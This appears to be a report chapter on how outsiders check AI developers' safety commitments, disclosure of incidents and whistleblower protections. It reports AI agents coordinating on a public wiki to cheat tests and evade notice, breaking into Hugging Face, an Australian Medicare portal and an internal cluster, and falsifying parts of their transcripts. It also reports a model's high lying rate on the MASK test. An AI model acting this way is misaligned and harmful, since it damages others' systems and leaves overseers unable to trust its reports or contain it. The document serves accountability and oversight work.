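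By 2026 companies were also selling new "modes" that let an existing model spend more computation on each question. Google's update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, according to Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

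That guess is plausible, but the argument against Google doesn't depend on it, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google's second answer may also be true, though the public record isn't enough to tell. If it is, the company kept its promise to evaluate but didn't publish the results.

Meta's case is similar. Fortune (2026) reported the release of its Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026, and systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* says that the launch included a "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta rolled the mode out gradually, and the separate safety report followed on 3 June. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found no new kinds of chemical or biological risk, but acknowledged that the extra reasoning improved the model's performance on capabilities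 that could be misused. The law firm ZwillGen explains that California's law covers "substantially modified" versions of a model, but lawyers could dispute whether a mode counts as one.

Checks of the public record don't work for internal deployment, where a company's own staff use a model that customers cannot, because there is no public release date and usually no public document. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended SB 53 so that summaries of risk assessments for internally used models go to the state confidentially. The models that most worried Axios's sources were internally deployed.

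### Comparing a system card with the safety framework

A document published on time can still reveal a shortfall if it contradicts another one. xAI's August 2025 framework set an unusually clear rule, which Gallagher summarises as not releasing a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and reported a rate of 71.9% in the model's own card. Drew reported in *xAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted this.

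xAI argued in the card that people would use the model for coding, not as a general assistant, so the score was not a serious concern. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that coding agents are hardly exempt from the risk of losing control of a model. The objection is persuasive, since an agent that writes and runs code can do more damage by deceiving its user than a chatbot can. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

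The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is less clear-cut because it concerns wording rather than a number. The group alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model in February 2026 without safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability.

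OpenAI said it had clarified the framework's ambiguous wording in the system card. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the model had shown no such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that its internal experts had confirmed this. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

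The two sides disagree about whether the safeguards were required, but barely about what OpenAI did. OpenAI says they were not required, and Gallagher points out that the company concedes on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler and Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion.

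Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguard is also weak in practice, because it applies only after the company has measured long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to do. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The group's stronger argument is that if OpenAI knew the wording was unclear, it could have changed the framework before releasing the model.

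California's attorney general has not publicly ruled on the allegation. In February the office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November concerns the agents' hacking that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that after the hacking, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models it used internally on a large scale.

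### The trackers

Several groups now make these comparisons systematically. The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker when their frameworks fell due in February 2025, and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Because the dashboard lists cases without scoring companies, it can't easily be used to rank them.

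By December 2025, twenty companies had accepted the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Never publishing a framework is a much greater failure than publishing a model card three weeks late, but reporters have no release day on which to cover it.

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

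Their scores need interpretation. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't make audio or images. Eleven got zero for protecting model weights, but a company might have excellent security and a good reason not to describe it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal agreements with the US government's AI safety institute, so the other companies didn't get the point for sharing information with government.

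Outsiders can at least check the paper's arithmetic, which they couldn't do with a percentage from an anonymous source. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. This commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could score at most 48 points in total. Eleven companies met none, three met two, and the remaining two scored lower than those three, so they can have met only one each. That makes 8 points, or 17%, so the 22.9% figure must be a mistake.

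The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, has a broader scope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, from training data to a model's economic effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

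Growing secrecy accounts for only part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Also, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some disclosure did decline. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but withheld both in 2025, though its overall score was among the best.

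The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading safety itself. For the July edition, seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and graded the companies in six areas. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual ones confidential, so readers can repeat the search for evidence but can't reproduce the grading. The institute also ran a survey, which five companies completed.

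The grades were poor, with a C+ for Anthropic and fails for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several panel members share its concerns. One of them is Stuart Russell, the expert witness in Musk's lawsuit. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to distrust the absolute grades. The ranking is probably more reliable, since a severe panel would presumably mark every company down, though Mistral's objection applies to the ranking too.

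| Developer | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | First scored in 2025 (14 out of 100) | F |

The agreement between the first and last columns is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups of scorers relied heavily on the same published documents. The transparency index and the White House study also share a method and two authors. The scores are not interchangeable. IBM leads the transparency index by a wide margin, but it met just over half of its White House commitments and is not among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published a safety framework.

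### What a document leaves out

The main advantage of these checks is that they can cover companies that newspapers can't investigate because the staff won't talk. Wang and colleagues asked the same 30 questions about OpenAI and Apple, although Apple rarely features in stories about AI safety.

A company can score well by writing good documents. OpenAI received every available point for testing its models against attack, both internally and externally, and another for reporting safety evaluations. The evidence covered 2024, the year its staff compressed GPT-4o's preparedness tests into about a week. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports because they thought companies should control their own scores. That is fair to the companies, but readers can't tell from a score whether a test was any good.

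A reader also can't tell from a card how hard the company looked for bad news. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced the company to slow down. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but the card would have looked much the same if it had.

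Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It had already published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to comply with that law. Gallagher objects that Anthropic's detailed promises are now voluntary and its binding ones are vague. Someone who compared Anthropic's conduct only with its current documents would find no breach. Watchtower is most useful for keeping the old versions, which make such changes possible to notice.

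It can be hard to prove that a document is missing. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, had launched Grok 4.5 in July without a model card. The company did publish one, so Park either missed it or wrote before it appeared. A tracker that records only whether a card exists would now list Grok 4.5 as documented, but SpaceXAI states in the card that its primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model, which is closer to a brochure than to a safety report.

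Scores also go out of date quickly. In the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, which was too early to include the Hugging Face break-in.

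## Outside detection of incidents that a developer had not disclosed

Anyone can notice a missing model card, because the developer promised to publish one with each release. Developers don't publish a comparable record of incidents, so an outsider who suspects an undisclosed incident has to find it. In late August 2026, two researchers found one on a nearly abandoned German website.

### The German wiki

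Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were searching the internet for signs of AI agents doing things they shouldn't. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May and June, the agents had turned the wiki into a message board, where they helped one another cheat on tests and avoid notice. Reuters reported this on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

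Published counts vary. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts on a site that had about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different agent names over six weeks. These differences matter little because other people have worked from the researchers' data and could expose a serious miscount.

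The agents' assigned task is less clear. The researchers' summary, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), describes a task that involved looking things up on the web, whereas Ars Technica describes a probable test of hacking ability. The researchers couldn't read the instructions, which were on the developer's computers.

### Linking the agents to OpenAI

About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name on an open wiki and a model can be wrong about who built it. The speed and number of the edits make a human prankster unlikely, but they don't rule out another company's agents.

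According to ICT Business, about 98.5% of the edits in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. This suggests a single operator but only slightly narrows down who it was, because many companies besides OpenAI use Azure.

Visits to the wiki by OpenAI staff are the best of the three links. Reuters reported repeated visits after the episode. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses. Staff might look at a strange website out of curiosity, but a rival's agents would have no reason to stop editing after those visits. The wiki's moderator had begun deleting pages in June, which could also have ended the activity, though the agents had kept going for a while by making backup pages.

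If OpenAI's staff did stop the agents, someone at the company knew about the wiki roughly two months before the public did, and probably before the Hugging Face break-in. If the visits came only afterwards, they show that OpenAI found out, but not that it did so early.

These clues are more independent of one another than several colleagues' accounts would be, because the agents chose the names, while the server recorded where the edits came from and who visited. OpenAI then settled the matter by acknowledging the episode over the weekend after the Reuters story, PYMNTS noted.

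### What insiders added and how OpenAI replied

The researchers could show that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki, but only people inside the company could say what its leaders knew. Two people "familiar with the matter" told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted.

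OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share in advance. The complaint is reasonable, but OpenAI had seen some of the material by the day before publication, when it disputed one expert's description of the agents' conduct as attempted hacking. It also had its own records, which were better than the researchers'.

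The spokesperson denied that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident." The sources had described resistance to a *wider* inquiry, so both statements could be true. The spokesperson added that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed "relevant" incidents, a term that leaves the company considerable discretion over which incidents count.

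In her account of the Reuters story, Nolan wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters did not call its sources employees or report any pressure on them to stay silent, so a reader who saw only Nolan's later article would think the evidence of a cover-up was stronger than it is.

In its weekend statement OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It argued that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The first argument has some merit, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, had described agents using outside systems to communicate without permission during training. But the post illustrated this with a hypothetical example, so readers could not have learned from it that a real website was involved,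 and the wiki's owners could not have recognised their own case. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting future incidents within weeks.

### The notice to the European Union

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that this date is needed to judge whether OpenAI complied with the law. If the report was sent in July, OpenAI told a regulator without telling the public, whereas a report sent on 5 September would suggest that OpenAI reported the incident only because Reuters had exposed it.

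Nolan gives the reporting deadline as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, but the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the notice doesn't prove that OpenAI considered the incident serious in the legal sense.

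American officials had already been asking about other incidents. On 4 August, a group of states asked OpenAI for all its material on any earlier unauthorised access by its models, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and colleagues wrote to the company on 10 August. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a follow-up letter that called OpenAI's 31 August reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had not released its logs. After the Reuters story, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

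### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to notice a July attack on its own systems. It announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know whose model was behind it.

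On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models had broken in during an internal test, and that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The timeline it published in August shows that it caught the problem later than Hugging Face did, which a reader of the July statement could easily have missed. OpenAI's agents found and shared Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The alert that set off OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Those dates support the anonymous sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, who said that OpenAI had noticed only well after the threat was contained.

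OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. It had also just voluntarily disclosed a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But it had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face breach, since investigators were already looking for the culprit, whereas nobody was looking for the owner of the agents on the wiki.

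The details took longer to emerge. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. In the accompanying post, it acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in early July had not known what this meant. No outsider could have found that out, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it.

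### What METR's report added

METR published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only two days but invited them back, the last time to provide fuller records after they pointed out gaps. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, relying heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

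The report found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, figures that OpenAI's July posts had not given. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to get the test's answers, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for later investigators, because a developer's own logs may be the only record of what its agents did.

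METR could add much less about disclosure because the terms of its review excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers therefore could not establish who had known what in May or June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

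METR took no payment but used free access to AI models worth about $400,000. It wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. The researchers who found the wiki did not have to accept any terms, but they could see only what the agents had left in public.

### The Australian health portal

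On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said the government did not believe any personal information had been accessed, and he criticised OpenAI's response.

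Almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request, make it possible to date the delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out:

- The agent broke in on 19 June.
- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, after another 29 days.
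- The public found out 14 days after that.

The first delay is partly excusable, because OpenAI had to find one event in a very large set of records. The second is much harder to defend, because the company already knew whose system its agent had entered. OpenAI replied to Casar's letter during those 29 days. If Ryan correctly described the questions from members of Congress, OpenAI declined to tell them about similar cases after its security team had written one up.

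OpenAI sent the email six days after the Reuters story about the wiki. The timing suggests that publicity may have led OpenAI to send it sooner, but the review had begun earlier and OpenAI might have sent the email anyway.

The Australian government also caused some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which doesn't fit with the company being determined to keep it secret.

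### Searching other websites

Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. By 10 September, a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The original researchers added ten more sites to their report, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one.

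These finds are much less certain than the first. Most consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers mostly couldn't tell which company was running the agents. The volunteers also searched for habits of agents they already knew about, so they were more likely to find OpenAI's agents than anyone else's. A long list of sites connected to OpenAI would therefore be poor evidence that its competitors had fewer incidents.

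### Why the method needs traces outside the company

The incidents of 2026 left very different amounts of evidence where outsiders could find it.

| Incident | When | Evidence outside OpenAI | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to DseWiki | May and June | Public pages and server logs | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | The agency's private systems | Australian government, 24 September |
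| Hugging Face breach | July | Hugging Face's private logs | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster | 13–19 July | None known | OpenAI, by 26 August |

In the last of these, agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own computers. This was arguably more alarming than thousands of posts on a forgotten wiki, but the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Moderators, victims and volunteers can't discover an incident in which agents touch nothing outside the company's network.

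Evidence on an outside system also helps only if somebody looks at it. Services Australia had the affected server for almost three months but learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The wiki edits were unusually easy to spot because there were thousands of them on a site that normally gets about two a year. The same messages scattered across busy websites might have gone unnoticed, and site owners who delete strange posts as spam may be destroying evidence.

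The searches may also get harder now that developers know about them. A company could isolate its agents properly, which would prevent incidents of this kind, or it could stop them from signing posts with its name, which would only make the posts harder to trace. Either way, volunteers would find fewer posts to attribute to that company, and they would have trouble telling which change it had made.

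## What insiders risk by speaking and what the law protects

METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. Its technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI fired Korbak and two of his colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

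The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company would not give specific reasons.

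### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

A week later the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In the letter and in posts on X, they gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing. According to the letter, he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing as the investigation went on.
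- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter says board members and top executives knew about his work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
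- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied having leaked information for a September article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model.

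OpenAI replied the next day that the three researchers had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Huo reported that OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

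### What each side has left unproved

OpenAI has not publicly identified any document that any of the three mishandled. Employers have good reasons not to say publicly why they fired someone, including the person's privacy and the risk of a libel suit. But those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would give Korbak nothing in writing, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to the three of them with its concerns. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to explain itself, because employment in California is normally "at will", which means a company can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, or for none.

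The claim that the policies were clear also fits poorly with the memo. One recommendation in the letter was that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI would have had less reason to agree if its rules were already clear. Still, it may have had a clear general rule against sharing secrets and only vague rules for an investigation nobody had planned for.

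The researchers have not proved their case either. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", which is a claim about OpenAI's motive, but they have published no message or memo that shows this motive. Their account does contain details that OpenAI could easily check. For example, its IT records should show whether Wang asked to have her access to the inbox removed. People who invent a story usually avoid such details, so her account is fairly credible. But it covers only one incident, and OpenAI alleges several violations.

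METR could say what Korbak told it but declined to comment. METR depends on OpenAI for future access, so its silence is not evidence for either side.

The timing of the firings looks bad for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of retaliation. On 12 September Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, and on 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by three advocates, including Koch, points out that the firings came two days after the signing. However, a company looking for a pretext could have acted at a less embarrassing time.

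The firings may frighten other staff whether or not they were justified. Employees who don't know what their colleagues were fired for are likely to avoid anything that resembles it, including ordinary work with evaluators. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but gives no figures. In July, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, so many were willing to take a position on safety then. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would support the researchers' claim.

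### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 Silicon UK relayed a report that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. It was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about the company's weak security. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8* (2024), the company also objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that governments would probably take over the development of artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner claimed that such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several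 dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

His case is very similar to Korbak's and Balesni's. OpenAI accused all of them of sharing too much with outsiders, and all of them replied that colleagues did the same. No public document settles either dispute. If the rules were unclear in 2024, OpenAI had more than two years to clarify them before it fired anyone else.

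In the other dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure had nothing to do with her objections. They add that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, which is true, but an outsider would find it almost as hard to rule out that the company's reason was genuine. Senior safety staff object to launches as part of their job, so many of those dismissed for any reason will have objected to something shortly before.

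### The gap that "A Right to Warn" described

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun withdrawing the exit agreements that threatened former staff's equity. The signers argued that this was not enough because ordinary confidentiality agreements still stopped them from speaking and whistleblower laws did not help.

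Most American whistleblower laws covering private companies protect people who report that their employer broke the law. A nurse who reports false billing or an accountant who reports fraud can point to a law that prohibits the conduct. An engineer who thinks that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon often can't, because there may be no law against training or releasing such a model. The engineer may therefore be unprotected even if the warning is correct.

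The signers asked companies to promise not to ban or punish criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

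Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the letter and the interviews around it, and suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements might be why. This is plausible but hard to test, because people with nothing serious to report would also have been vague. The article mentioned only one specific complaint, about Microsoft's test in India, which Microsoft later confirmed.

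Legislators can close the gap by protecting people who report a serious danger, whether or not it is illegal, or by turning more safety duties into law, so that more reports of danger are also reports of lawbreaking.

### How the rules compare

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected people who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage). Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, but they leave out that the act also protects people who report a breach of the act itself. The act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework does not need to show a catastrophic risk.

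SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify. A software engineer or recruiter who came across evidence of such a risk might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees but mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
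|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Managers, colleagues with authority to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive (in force) | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and, on conditions, the public | Set by each country, including interim relief and compensation |
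| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI employees | Breaches of federal law, a "substantial and specific" danger, or security gaps that could let someone steal the technology | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Complaint to the Labor Department, then court; reinstatement, back pay and damages |

SB 53 also makes it easier for a dismissed employee to win a case. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This may be difficult for a company that gave its reasons only orally.

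But SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they were the only reason OpenAI fired him. The act protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and METR is a private non-profit. Developers' promises to open up to outside evaluators therefore depend on employees who have little legal protection when they talk to those evaluators.

The European Union extends whistleblower protection mainly by making more conduct illegal. Its whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. That act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger can be a breach. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a channel through which people who work with model providers can report anonymously and answer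 follow-up questions. An employee in San Francisco could send a report there, but would have trouble using European law to reverse a dismissal in California.

Unusually for an American state, New York has a labour law that protects private-sector workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. But most OpenAI and Anthropic employees work in California.

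Staff also need to know that these channels exist and to trust them. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief directors at least quarterly. Outsiders know little about how well such channels work. Of the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety index, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy doesn't show whether anyone uses it. An anonymous survey of a company's whole staff could show this if most people answered. A survey of volunteers recruited by a whistleblower charity would be less reliable, because people with grievances would be more likely to reply.

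### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) followed the same day. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the federal proposals because it would protect people who warn of a danger that is not yet illegal. They note that federal law has applied the bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The bill's provision on security gaps would also have fit the case of William Saunders, who told the Senate that OpenAI engineers could have stolen its models.

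In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so an amendment has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill, but leaders of the two chambers often drop amendments when they negotiate the final text.

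Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a third proposal that month, the Great American AI Act, as a draft for public comment, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). It would protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, inside or outside the company, and would stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. It would also restrict state AI laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. If that restriction applied to SB 53's whistleblower section, employees in California could lose some rights while gaining others.

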